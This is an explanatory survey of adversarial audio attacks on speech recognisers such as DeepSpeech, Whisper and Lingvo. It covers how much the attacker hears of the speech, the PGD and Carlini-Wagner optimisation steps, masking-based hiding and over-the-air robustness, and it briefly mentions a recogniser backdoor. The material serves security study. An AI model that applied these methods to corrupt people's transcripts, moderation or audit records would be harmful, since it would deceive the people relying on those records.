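# What the attacker can hear: full-waveform, universal and prefix-observing adversarial attacks on speech recognition

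## Speech recognition, adversarial sound and how the damage is measured

Automatic speech recognition turns speech into text for voice assistants, dictation programs, live captions and transcription services. Current systems are neural networks that have learned the mapping from sound to text from large collections of audio. A small change to a neural network's input, computed to cause an error, can make the output wrong even where a person would notice little difference. Researchers studied this effect first in image classifiers and then in speech recognition, where the change is an added sound called the perturbation. The recogniser under attack is called the victim model. How badly it errs depends on the loudness of the perturbation, the type of recogniser, the attacker's access to it, and whether the attacker knows all of the speech, none of it or only its beginning before acting.

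### From samples to words

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. This list is the waveform, and an attacker can alter any entry in it. Speech recognisers commonly work with 16,000 samples a second, so three seconds of speech make 48,000 samples. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, write the recording as a vector x of signed 16-bit values, which are whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

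Many recognisers first cut the waveform into short overlapping frames and measure how much energy each frame holds at different pitches. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, which uses 25-millisecond frames, starts a new one every 10 milliseconds and records 80 frequency bands for each. Wav2Vec 2.0, a model from Facebook's AI laboratory, takes the raw samples of the waveform instead.

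Either way, the network has far more frames than letters, and nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this by having the network output, for each frame, a probability for every letter and for an extra "blank" symbol. A sequence of frame labels becomes text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. In Carlini and Wagner's example, with ε for the blank, the sequence a a b ε ε b becomes "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would have merged into one.

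Many label sequences collapse to the same text. For example, CC-A-TT and -C-A-T- both give "CAT", where the dash is the blank. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse to it, and the probability of each sequence is the product of its frame probabilities. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, so it is low when the network assigns the text a high probability. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss of the correct transcript. An attacker adjusts the sound without changing the network, for instance to raise that same loss.

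In *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) say the main weakness of CTC is that it treats frames as independent: given the audio, one frame's label does not affect the next, so the model does not learn which letters or words tend to follow one another. An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper does learn this. Its encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder then produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, conditioning each token on the audio and the text so far. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an audio-conditional language model. It can use context to recover a damaged syllable, but it can also produce a fluent mistake. Early versions of Whisper, for example, filled in plausible speaker names that were almost always wrong.

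In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations built against CTC models hardly disturbed a small version of Whisper. They suggest that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to override local damage. That is plausible, but Whisper also differs from their CTC models in its training data and input format, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these three differences.

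Recognisers also differ in when they produce text. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), a technical report from the French company Mistral, makes the usual distinction between offline recognisers, which have the entire recording before they start, and streaming recognisers, which must output words before later audio exists. Mistral reports that, averaged over 13 languages, its streaming model's errors fell from 10.8 per hundred words at a delay of 240 milliseconds to 8.7 at 480 milliseconds and 6.7 at 2.4 seconds, compared with 8.2 for Whisper working offline.

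The distinction between streaming and offline recognition is not sharp in practice. According to *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026), the official streaming mode of Qwen3-ASR transcribes everything recorded so far again every two seconds and keeps its earlier output fixed. Nor does the time at which the recogniser runs determine how long the attacker has. An attacker who disturbs a live conversation has to act before the sentence is over, even if the software processes the complete file the next morning, while one who already has the recording can spend hours on the perturbation.

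### The added sound and its purpose

The perturbation δ is a second list of numbers, the same length as x. The attacker adds the two lists sample by sample, and the recogniser M receives x + δ. M(x) is the transcript of the clean speech, and M(x + δ) is the transcript under attack. The speech is unchanged wherever δ is zero, so a perturbation may cover the whole utterance or a few seconds of it.

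In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a transcript and looks for a δ that makes the recogniser output exactly that transcript. Carlini and Wagner count an attempt as a success only if the output contains no misspelling and no extra character. In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript will do.

Carlini and Wagner had little interest in untargeted attacks because, they remark, turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an adversary. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) pass over untargeted attacks for the same reason in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. *TransferBreaker* (2026) argues that untargeted attacks are useful because an attacker may want to make speech unreliable as a record, and a bad enough transcript defeats moderation, keyword search and audit logs. The two positions mostly concern different amounts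 of damage. One wrong letter is useless to nearly any attacker, but a transcript with a third of its words wrong is hard to search. Evaluating an untargeted attack therefore requires measuring how wrong the transcript is, whereas counting successes can be enough for a targeted one. The two scores cannot be converted into each other, so a 100% success rate in one paper cannot be compared with a 30% error rate in another.

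Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because the perturbation has to produce one particular, often long, output. *TransferBreaker* notes that a recogniser proven to keep its correct output under every untargeted attack would also be safe from targeted attacks, but it does not prove that any system has this robustness.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of degree is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the recogniser's output with the words the speaker said, in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of error:

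WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "turn on the lights" and the recogniser outputs "turn off the light please", it has substituted "off" for "on" and "light" for "lights", and inserted "please". These three errors over four words give a rate of 3/4, or 75%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. If the speaker says only "stop" and the output is "stop it right now", three insertions over one word give 300%.

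The formula counts all errors equally. In the example, "off" reverses the command and "light" changes almost nothing, yet each adds 25 points. Formatting can also distort the figure. Radford and colleagues found that a transcript a human would accept may still score badly because of differences in style, and that standardising the text first cut the measured WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, likewise remove punctuation, capitals and filler words before counting errors.

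The WER over many recordings also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one utterance has four words and three errors, and another has sixteen words and one error. Pooling all the words gives four errors in twenty, a corpus-level WER of 20%. Averaging the two separate rates, 75% and 6.25%, gives about 41%. Short utterances can strongly affect the second figure, so comparing attacks requires knowing which of the two each paper reports.

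Because no recogniser is perfect on clean speech, the damage from a perturbation is the rise in WER over the clean rate. In the March 2026 edition of their comparison, which covered 86 systems, Srivastav and colleagues reported an average WER on short English recordings of 5.42% for the best system and 7.44% for the current large version of Whisper. The best CTC model ranked only 34th, at 7.40%, but was many times faster than Whisper. Clean error also varies a great deal with the material. Xie and colleagues measured about 2% for their version of Wav2Vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 26% on Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment. An attacked WER of 30% would therefore mean 28 points of damage on LibriSpeech and four on Common Voice.

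### Loudness and audibility

Any recogniser fails if the added sound is loud enough, so an error rate means little without a limit on the perturbation. The usual limit is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

The double bars with the square stand for energy, the sum of the squared samples. At 20 dB the logarithm is 2, so the speech has 10², or 100, times the energy of the perturbation. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so the perturbation's amplitude is one tenth of the speech's. Higher values mean quieter perturbations relative to the speech. At 0 dB the two have equal energy, and at 30 dB the speech has 1,000 times as much.

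When Xie and colleagues added white noise to speech at an SNR of 20 dB, the WER stayed within 0.2% of the clean figure. The errors in an attack at the same SNR therefore come from the computed shape of the perturbation rather than its strength.

Papers calculate decibels in different ways. Xie and colleagues compare the perturbation with the speech in the stretch it covers. For a three-second perturbation in a twelve-second recording of even loudness, comparing it with the entire recording instead would add 6 dB to the SNR of the same sound. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks rather than energy and report the result as a negative number, so −20 dB in their paper means that the perturbation's largest sample is one tenth of the speech's largest sample.

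*SirenAttack* (2019) says that noise must leave a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB to be imperceptible, a figure it attributes to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the record companies' trade body. Its own perturbations fall short of that threshold. The threshold is an unreliable guide to what people hear because the ratio is calculated from total energy over the whole recording, while a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. A small perturbation can therefore be audible and a larger one inaudible. For example, a faint whistle in a pause may stand out, while the same energy under a strong vowel disappears. Qin and colleagues based their attack on frequency masking. They first found a small perturbation that worked, then dropped the cap on its size and required only that it stay below the speech's masking threshold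 at each frequency. They also report that people can hear Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, although these are very quiet.

Xie and colleagues prefer SNR to a cap on individual samples because the ear responds to energy. SNR is some improvement, but it is still a single number for a whole stretch of sound and doesn't account for frequency. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked 200 volunteers how similar altered clips sounded to the originals. The rank correlation between SNR and their ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be full agreement, and 0.26 when the volunteers chose the closer of two versions. This was a hard test for SNR because the clips were music and some of the alterations changed pitch or speed. A slightly faster recording sounds much like the original but differs from it at nearly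 every sample. SNR matches perception better for plain added noise. In the listening study of *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), perceived quality rose steadily as the noise became quieter.

So SNR can be used to rank louder and softer versions of one kind of sound, and to hold competing attacks to the same loudness limit. But it can't show that a listener would not notice the attacks, which requires tests with human listeners that Xie and colleagues did not run.

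### Knowing the model and knowing the speech

With white-box access, the attacker has the victim model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. For each of the 48,000 samples in a three-second clip, the gradient gives the change in loss if that sample rose slightly, so the attacker knows which way to push it. With black-box access, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. Qin and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can send audio to the system and read the output. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) assumes still less. Its attacker computes the perturbation without access to the target model, using a public substitute (a surrogate), and hopes that it transfers.

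*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats white-box results as an upper bound on what attacks can do, because production systems rarely expose their internals. White-box access is more realistic for speech recognition than this suggests, since 74 of the 86 systems that Srivastav and colleagues list are open-source, and anyone can download such a model and compute its gradients.

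"White-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's access to the model, not to the speech. Xie and colleagues optimised the universal perturbation they built as a comparison directly against the victim model, so it is white-box, but it is a fixed sound that does not depend on the sentence it will cover. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the attacker has the complete clean recording, but the target model is closed. Access to the model determines which model's gradients the attacker can compute, and access to the speech determines whether the input x in that computation is the sentence under attack or only other people's sentences, collected beforehand.

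## Three levels of information about the speech under attack

An attack is a rule that turns whatever the attacker has observed of the speech into a sound. Xie and colleagues classify attacks by the input to that rule. They write H(x) for the part of the utterance x that the attacker observes before acting, so that the perturbation is

δ = f(H(x))

H is the information operator and f is the rule. The rule may be a search that runs for an hour, a neural network that needs a few milliseconds, or a recording that the attacker plays regardless of the speech. Within the loudness limit, the attacker looks for the f that gives the highest word error rate over the utterances they are likely to encounter.

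### All of the utterance, none of it, or the beginning

If H(x) = x, the attacker has every sample and can compute a perturbation for that one recording. Xie and colleagues call this perfect information, and an attack that uses it is a full-waveform attack. If H(x) = ∅, the attacker has observed none of the present utterance. The rule then has no input, so it always gives the same sound, a universal perturbation that the attacker computed beforehand on other people's speech. In the third case, partial information, H(x) contains only the samples before a moment t_p. These samples are the observed prefix, and an attack that uses them is a prefix-observing attack.

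A prefix-observing attacker cannot start the perturbation at t_p, because recording, computing and playing take time. This total delay is the injection delay, τ. The perturbation then covers the target window, which has length Δ and runs from t_p + τ to t_p + τ + Δ. For example, an attacker who listens for two seconds, needs half a second and plays a three-second perturbation covers the speech from 2.5 to 5.5 seconds. The half second between the prefix and the window is unperturbed, as is everything after 5.5 seconds. Xie and colleagues took the delay and the window from *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021), which aimed to protect speakers from eavesdropping software.

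Xie and colleagues call an attack admissible if H(x) is measurable with respect to the information available at t_p, which means that the input to the rule can be computed from the prefix alone. One can test this with two utterances that agree sample for sample until t_p and differ afterwards. An admissible attack gives both the same perturbation, so different perturbations show that the attack used information from the later speech.

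The rule limits only what the attacker measures. They may transcribe the prefix, guess the speaker's accent or ask a language model for the next ten words, since each of these is a function of the prefix. Xie and colleagues use such a forecast in their attack and describe it as a way round the limit on what the attacker can hear. By their own definition, though, the forecast contains no information about this utterance that was not already in the prefix. It adds general knowledge of English, which an ideal rule f would already include. No actual rule is ideal, so the forecast may still help a great deal in practice.

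The experiments by Xie and colleagues fail a strict two-utterance check in one detail. To hold every perturbation at exactly 20 dB, they scale it by the energy of the speech in the target window, which the attacker has not heard yet. Two utterances that begin the same way but differ in loudness later therefore get the same perturbation at different volumes. The universal perturbation is scaled in the same way, so its H(x) is not quite empty either. Xie and colleagues argue that a real attacker would set the volume in advance. When they estimated the energy from the prefix instead, the SNR shifted by 1.3 dB at the median and by 3.4 dB at the 90th percentile. These shifts are small enough that the classification still holds.

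### Model access, computing speed and room to act

The attacker's level of information about the speech does not depend on their access to the victim model. For example, in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) built a prefix-observing attack for an attacker who can only query the model and read its confidence scores.

A faster computer does not move an attacker from one level to another either. According to Gong and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's method takes about an hour per recording. Even if it took a microsecond, it would still need the complete recording as input, and once a live speaker has finished the sentence there is nothing left to disturb. Faster computation only shortens the delay, and even at τ = 0 the target window starts with samples that nobody has heard yet. Computation is also only part of the delay. Chiquier and colleagues' network took 14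 milliseconds to produce a perturbation, but they aimed it half a second ahead to leave time for recording and playback.

In live speech, the more an attacker hears, the fewer samples they can still change. Gong and colleagues point out that at the start of an utterance the attacker can alter all of it but has heard nothing, which makes a good perturbation hard to find, while by the end they have heard everything and can alter nothing. With a half-second delay, an attacker who listens to the first second of a ten-second utterance can still alter 8.5 seconds of speech, while one who listens for eight seconds can alter 1.5 seconds.

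Their own attacker never settles on a single moment t_p. At each time t the perturbation is

r_t = g(x₁, x₂, …, x_{t−d−1})

where d is the delay, so it may depend on everything up to shortly before. The attacker starts with a guess and corrects it as more speech arrives, although sounds already played cannot be taken back. Seconds are in any case a rough measure of what the attacker has learned. In Gong and colleagues' example, the attack's estimates hardly moved during the silence before a word and changed sharply once the speaker began. A prefix that consists of silence is worth almost nothing, however long it lasts.

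A fair test of how much an attacker gains from hearing more of the speech must let every attacker change the same part of the recording. Carlini and Wagner's attacker has the whole recording and may also alter all of it, so comparing it with a prefix-observing attacker would mix the two advantages. Xie and colleagues avoid this with a full-waveform comparison attack that uses the complete utterance but changes only the three-second window that the prefix-observing attacks change.

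### A worked case

Gong and colleagues use a drawing of signals in two clusters to show why observing a prefix helps an attacker. The first point of a signal reveals its cluster, which determines whether it is best to push the second point up or down.

Suppose an attacker faces 30 utterances. In 21 of them (70%) the rest of the utterance is type 1, and in nine (30%) it is type 2. Pushing the sound "up" defeats the recogniser on type 1 and does nothing to type 2, and pushing it "down" does the reverse. The attacker can push only one way in each utterance. An attacker who has heard nothing does best by always pushing up, which succeeds 21 times.

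Now suppose the attacker hears a prefix that sometimes contains a cue, such as a rising pitch. The cue occurs in 20 of the 30 utterances, and 18 of those 20 are of type 1. Of the ten utterances without it, only three are of type 1. Pushing up after the cue succeeds 18 times, and pushing down without it succeeds seven times, for a total of 25. An attacker with the complete utterance always knows the type and succeeds all 30 times. This is impossible in live speech, because the attacker can't be certain of the type until the speech it needs to disturb is over.

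A weaker cue may not help the attacker at all. Suppose the cue occurs in 15 of the 30 utterances, and that 12 of those 15 are of type 1, as are nine of the other 15. The probability of type 1 is then 80% when the cue is present and 60% when it is absent, so the cue does carry information about what comes next. But type 1 is more likely either way, so the attacker pushes up every time and succeeds on 21 utterances, the same number as if it had ignored the cue.

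| What the attacker observes | Best rule | Successes in 30 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always up | 21 | 70% |
| Weak cue (80% or 60% type 1) | Always up | 21 | 70% |
| Strong cue (90% or 30% type 1) | Up with the cue, down without it | 25 | 83.3% |
| The complete utterance | Match the type | 30 | 100% |

Listening for the cue also delays the perturbation, so some utterances may end before it can start. If this happens to one in five utterances of each type, the attacker with the strong cue drops from 25 successes to 20 and does worse than the one who never listened. The two do equally well when 16% of utterances are lost this way.

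The example leaves out compromises, sounds that work fairly well on both types of utterance. Chiquier and colleagues train a network to find one pattern that disrupts all the likely continuations, because they consider the speech itself too uncertain to predict. They call this hedging the bet. Suppose the attacker has a compromise that works on 80% of the utterances of either type. Using it every time gives 24 successes without any listening. With the strong cue, the best rule is to push up after the cue and use the compromise otherwise, which gives 18 + 8 = 26 successes. The cue now adds two successes instead of four. Hearing a prefix helps most when the recogniser's weak points differ between utterances and no single sound exploits them all.

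### Why more information cannot lower the best result

Suppose two attackers observe H₁(x) and H₂(x), and the second can compute the first's observation from their own, so that H₁(x) = g(H₂(x)) for some function g. For any rule f that the first attacker might use to choose a perturbation, the second can apply f to g(H₂(x)) and play the same perturbation on every utterance, which gives the same error rate. The second attacker may also have other rules available, so the highest error rate they can achieve is at least as high as the first's.

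Write V(H) for the highest average error rate that any rule can reach with H. For a fixed target window that begins after the second second,

V(∅) ≤ V(first second) ≤ V(first two seconds) ≤ V(x)

because an attacker who has heard two seconds can disregard the second one, and anybody can disregard everything.

Decision theorists call this result Good's theorem, after a note that I. J. Good published in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives a short proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. Someone who decides without looking picks one act and averages its value over all possible findings, while someone who looks first picks the best act for each finding and then averages. The second average is never lower, but it is higher only if some finding would change the act, and no finding from the weak cue would.

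The theorem has conditions, and attacks on live speech can easily break them. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that looking must take up no time or opportunities and must not affect the events on which success depends. Skyrms adds that the same acts must be available afterwards. His example is a film scene in which Costello lights a match to check it, which uses it up. Similarly, an attacker who waits to hear more speech can no longer change the samples that have gone by. The inequality therefore holds only between attackers with the same target window, loudness limit and access to the model. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a longer prefix also moves the window to a later part of the utterance, so their scores for different prefix lengths do not test the inequality.

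V(H) also assumes that the attacker finds the best possible rule. Actual attackers use a search that stops after some number of steps, or a network with limited training. Xie and colleagues report that their forecasting attack, which heard only the beginning of the speech, did more damage than their full-waveform attack at every setting without delay. Both attacks had the same window and loudness limit, so the full-waveform search missed perturbations at least as damaging as those the forecasting attack produced.

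Ahmed and Salow discuss a stranger failure. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, and can narrow its position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. The neighbours are even if the true position is odd, and odd if it is even, so a person who looks and then bets on the likelier of odd and even always loses. The inequality for attackers still holds here because it compares complete rules, and a machine programmed in advance to place the opposite bet after each glance would always win using the same observations. In practice, an attacker who trains a network on too little speech may learn a rule that uses the prefix badly, and would then do better to ignore it.

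More information never lowers the best result an attacker can achieve, but it may add nothing. How much it adds depends on the recogniser and on the other perturbations available. Xie and colleagues write that attack performance is "proportional to the information available to the attacker", which is a stronger claim than the argument supports.

### The attacker's own sound

In Xie and colleagues' scheme, the attacker listens once, until t_p, and then acts without learning anything more. They give the attacker no further listening because, once the perturbation δ is playing, a microphone picks up w = x + δ instead of the clean speech x. They assume that nobody can recover x from w, so the attacker's uncertainty about the speech rises.

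But the attacker made δ and knows it. If the microphone really received x + δ, the attacker could recover x exactly by subtracting δ. The premise therefore also depends on the physical channel being non-invertible, an assumption that Xie and colleagues state. This means that the loudspeaker, room and microphone alter the sound in a way that the attacker cannot undo. Chiquier and colleagues make the milder assumption that sounds add up apart from reverberation. They also criticise universal perturbations because a defender can subtract them. If knowing a fixed sound is enough to remove it, an attacker can also remove a freshly computed one, because the attacker knows that sound too.

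A real room lies somewhere between these assumptions. The attacker's microphone picks up the speech plus a version of δ altered by the loudspeaker and by reflections from the walls. Removing δ requires estimating these changes. Speakerphones do this constantly to stop a caller's voice from returning as an echo, but they don't remove it completely. The attacker would therefore realistically lose some information about the speech, but not all of it. The loudness limit also makes a total loss less likely, because it keeps the perturbation far quieter than the speech at the victim's microphone. However, if the attacker's microphone is next to their own loudspeaker, the perturbation is much louder there relative to the speech.

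Attacks that transcribe what they record can also spoil their own transcripts. Xie and colleagues transcribe with the victim model, whose output the perturbation is designed to ruin, so an attacker who kept listening this way would get bad transcripts. A different recogniser, such as Whisper, might solve this, since their perturbations hardly affected it.

In Gong and colleagues' formula, the attacker still receives clean speech while the perturbation plays. Their experiment leaves out distortion in the air, so it does not show that this works in a room. Chiquier and colleagues' formula also computes each new half second of perturbation from clean earlier speech, although they did play the attack aloud in two real settings.

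The difference can be large. With a window from 2.5 to 5.5 seconds, an attacker who stopped listening at 2.0 seconds plays the last sample using speech that is 3.5 seconds old. With the same half-second delay, an attacker who kept listening could use speech up to 5.0 seconds. The second attacker can always imitate the first, so their best result is at least as good. The cut-off at t_p is therefore a design choice, and live attackers who can subtract their own sound may do better than results obtained with the cut-off suggest.

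### Cases that strain the three categories

When a politician reads out a speech that the press office published that morning, an attacker in the hall can know every word in advance but none of the waveform, because the text does not determine the voice, the pace or the pauses. The script is not a function of the observed prefix, so using it breaks the admissibility rule even though it does not violate causality. The general formula covers this situation because H(x) can stand for the transcript, with or without the prefix, but the three named cases do not. Neither the script nor the prefix can be computed from the other, so we cannot say in general which is more useful to the attacker. Xie and colleagues tested an attack that received the recogniser's own transcript of the target window, and they treat it as a reference point that violates causality. An attacker with a published speech could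 have much the same information legitimately.

Xie and colleagues call full-waveform attacks retroactive, because the speaker finishes before the computation does. This is true of spontaneous speech, but a broadcast advertisement is the same every time. An attacker who records it on Monday can compute a perturbation overnight and play it over Tuesday's broadcast. This attacker has H(x) = x and still acts in real time, but doesn't know exactly when to start. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, point out that attacks made for one recording typically have to line up with it to the exact sample. At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels about two centimetres per sample, so even moving the loudspeaker slightly changes the alignment.

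An attacker may know only when the speech begins, for example from watching the speaker's lips through a window. H(x) is then a single number, the start time. This attacker knows more than one who has no information about the speech and less than one who has heard a prefix that includes the first word. The attack would still usually be called "universal" because the perturbation is a fixed sound, but it needs the start time if the sound has to start with the first word, rather than working from any starting point.

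A digital attacker can even get full information about live speech. *GhostWord* (2026) concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a recogniser during training, but its account of how to insert a trigger also applies here. Over the air, the attacker has to emit the sound while the victim is speaking and cannot know when a given word will come. An attacker who controls the audio on its way to the recogniser can instead hold it back in chunks of two to ten seconds, examine each chunk, alter it and pass it on. Within a chunk this is a full-waveform attack on a live stream, though the user might notice the delay. It is possible because the attacker can still change buffered audio after the words have been spoken, which is too late for sound in a room.

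The word "prefix" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Xie and colleagues use it for the victim's own speech, which the attacker hears but does not alter. In *GhostPrefix*, it is an artificial sound of about one second that the attacker plays before the speech, without having heard any of it. The recogniser receives x̂ ⊕ x, the segment x̂ followed by the unaltered speech x, whereas an additive attack would give it x + δ. *Muting Whisper* (2024) explains that such a segment has to be universal because it plays before the speaker has said anything, so the attacker cannot fit it to the words that follow. The attack uses one sound, chosen to make Whisper likely to end the transcript at once across a whole collection of training utterances.

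A prepended segment therefore belongs with H(x) = ∅, at the extreme early end of Gong and colleagues' trade-off. Liu, Innuganti and Yan call their attack synchronisation-free because it works regardless of when the speech begins or what it contains. The segment must still come first in the audio that the recogniser processes, so the attacker must either know roughly when the recogniser starts or repeat the sound. Its loudness is also hard to compare with that of an additive perturbation, because no speech overlaps with it and nothing masks it for a listener. Liu, Innuganti and Yan deal with this by shaping the segment to resemble everyday noises such as notification tones, car horns or ventilation.

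## Attacks that see the whole recording

An attacker who has the complete recording can refine a perturbation before anyone else receives the audio. They can add a candidate perturbation, run the result through a copy of the victim model, check the transcript and improve the perturbation, repeating this thousands of times if necessary. Most full-waveform attacks are versions of this search. They differ mainly in the transcript that guides the search and in how they keep the perturbation quiet.

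### The search, step by step

The search usually starts from δ = 0, the clean recording, and repeats five steps:

1. Run x + δ through the victim model to get its probabilities for letters or tokens.
2. Compute the loss against a transcript. A targeted attack uses the transcript the attacker wants and tries to lower the loss. An untargeted attack uses the true transcript and tries to raise it.
3. Trace the loss back through the network to get the gradient for each sample of the waveform.
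4. Move every sample slightly in the direction that helps.
5. Cut back any part of δ that exceeds the loudness limit.

The standard untargeted version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *TransferBreaker* writes as

x*ₖ₊₁ = Π( x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x*ₖ; y)) )

Here x*ₖ is the altered recording after k rounds, y is the true transcript and ℓ is the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every sample moves up or down by the same step α. If a sample is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 10 and α = 2, a sample that keeps rising is 10 above its original value after five rounds. A sixth step would take it to 12 above, so the projection returns it to 10. If its gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers it to 8.

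Despite its name, this version performs gradient ascent, adding the gradient step to increase the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead and replaces y with the desired transcript. Qin and colleagues use this targeted version as the first stage of their attack.

A short calculation shows why such small changes can do so much. Close to the original recording, the loss changes roughly in a straight line:

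ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at sample i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε, the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ. The loss then rises by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, with all the samples pushing the same way. In random noise, most of the pushes cancel out. If all the gradient entries were equally large, the computed perturbation would raise the loss of a 48,000-sample clip about 219 times (√48,000) as much as typical random noise of the same amplitude. This is a large part of the reason why white noise at 20 dB barely affects a transcript that a computed sound can ruin.

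The gradient predicts the loss well only for small changes to the recording. When Carlini and Wagner made the whole change in one step, using the fast gradient sign method, they could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first as the step grew, but soon levelled off. Recomputing the gradient after each of many small steps avoids this problem.

PGD also maximises the loss rather than the word error rate, so it can keep making one word less probable after the recogniser has already got it wrong, while leaving the neighbouring words intact. This may partly explain why PGD did worse than a forecasting attack in the comparison by Xie and colleagues.

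### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Ideally, a targeted attacker would look for the quietest δ that makes the transcript exactly t. But a transcript either matches or it doesn't, so this condition gives gradient descent little to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore solve a softer problem:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The first term is the energy of the perturbation, so minimising it makes the perturbation quieter. The second is the CTC loss of the target transcript t, so minimising it makes the recogniser more likely to output t. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the energy. The constraint caps the perturbation's peak relative to the peak of the speech. After each success, the attack lowers the cap τ and continues from the current solution, until the search fails. It minimises energy under a cap because minimising the peak directly tends to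 make the search oscillate around a solution.

Minimising the CTC loss makes some unnecessary changes to the audio. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", lowering the loss also makes the A more like an A, although only the X needs to change. Carlini and Wagner's second version starts from the solution found with the CTC loss, fixes which letter belongs to which frame, and stops optimising a frame once the right letter is the most probable. It also gives each frame its own constant c, so that one difficult letter does not make the whole perturbation louder.

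### DeepSpeech, 2018

The best earlier targeted attack, Houdini, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, using 100 recordings from Common Voice and ten randomly chosen wrong transcripts as targets for each. Every attempt succeeded, taking about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when they computed ten at once.

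| Task | Mean distortion | Perturbation's peak, as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Wrong sentence, second version | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Sentence hidden in classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech can output at most fifty characters a second, because it produces one character per frame. Erasing speech was the easiest task. The perturbations behind the second version's figure are only sure to work if the recogniser picks the most likely label for each frame. If it compares several candidate texts, as many recognisers do, the output often resembles the target without matching it.

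The perturbations were also fragile. Random noise too faint to disturb ordinary speech destroyed the chosen transcript. Making the attack robust to such noise required about 10 dB of extra distortion, and making it robust to MP3 compression required about 15 dB. None worked after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone.

### Hiding the sound

Qin and colleagues addressed audibility with the masking threshold described earlier. Their second stage adds a penalty to the loss:

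ℓ_θ = average over frequencies k of max( p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0 )

where p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k and θₓ(k) is the masking threshold there, so only sound above the threshold costs anything. The search gives the penalty more weight while the attack succeeds and less when it fails.

They tested the method on Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and target sentences of about the same length as the originals. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the target sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without a mistake.

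The listening tests are unusually thorough for this literature. When people heard one clip and were asked whether it contained any noise, 19% said yes for clean speech, 23% for the masked attack and 66% for Carlini and Wagner's. The difference between clean speech and the masked attack was not statistically significant. But when listeners could compare the attacked clip with the original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who hears the recording once would therefore probably not notice the attack, but a listener with both versions has a fair chance of finding it.

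### Through the air

A room adds echoes, and the loudspeaker and microphone add noise and remove some frequencies. Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations never succeeded in simulated rooms. They then averaged the loss over many random room simulations during the search, so that the perturbation had to work in many different rooms. In 100 new simulated rooms, about 63% of attempts succeeded, or 50% with masking added. But 83% of listeners heard noise in the masked version, compared with 6% for clean speech in the same test. Qin and colleagues did not get the attack to work fully in a real room.

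Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, played their sounds aloud. They hid three phrases of two or three words in two four-second music clips and attacked DeepSpeech from half a metre away and by FM radio. Their search limited the perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, simulated echoes with 615 recorded room responses and added random noise. Without the room responses, the perturbation had to be about 4 dB stronger than the music. With them, the same phrase worked with the perturbation 9.3 dB weaker than the music in one clip and 11.8 dB weaker in the other.

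For all six combinations of clip and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma found a perturbation that worked in all ten plays over the loudspeaker and all ten over the radio. However, they had played about 500 intermediate versions of each combination and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version that works 90% of the time would pass all 20 plays about 12% of the time, so with this many candidates the true success rate may be somewhat below 100%.

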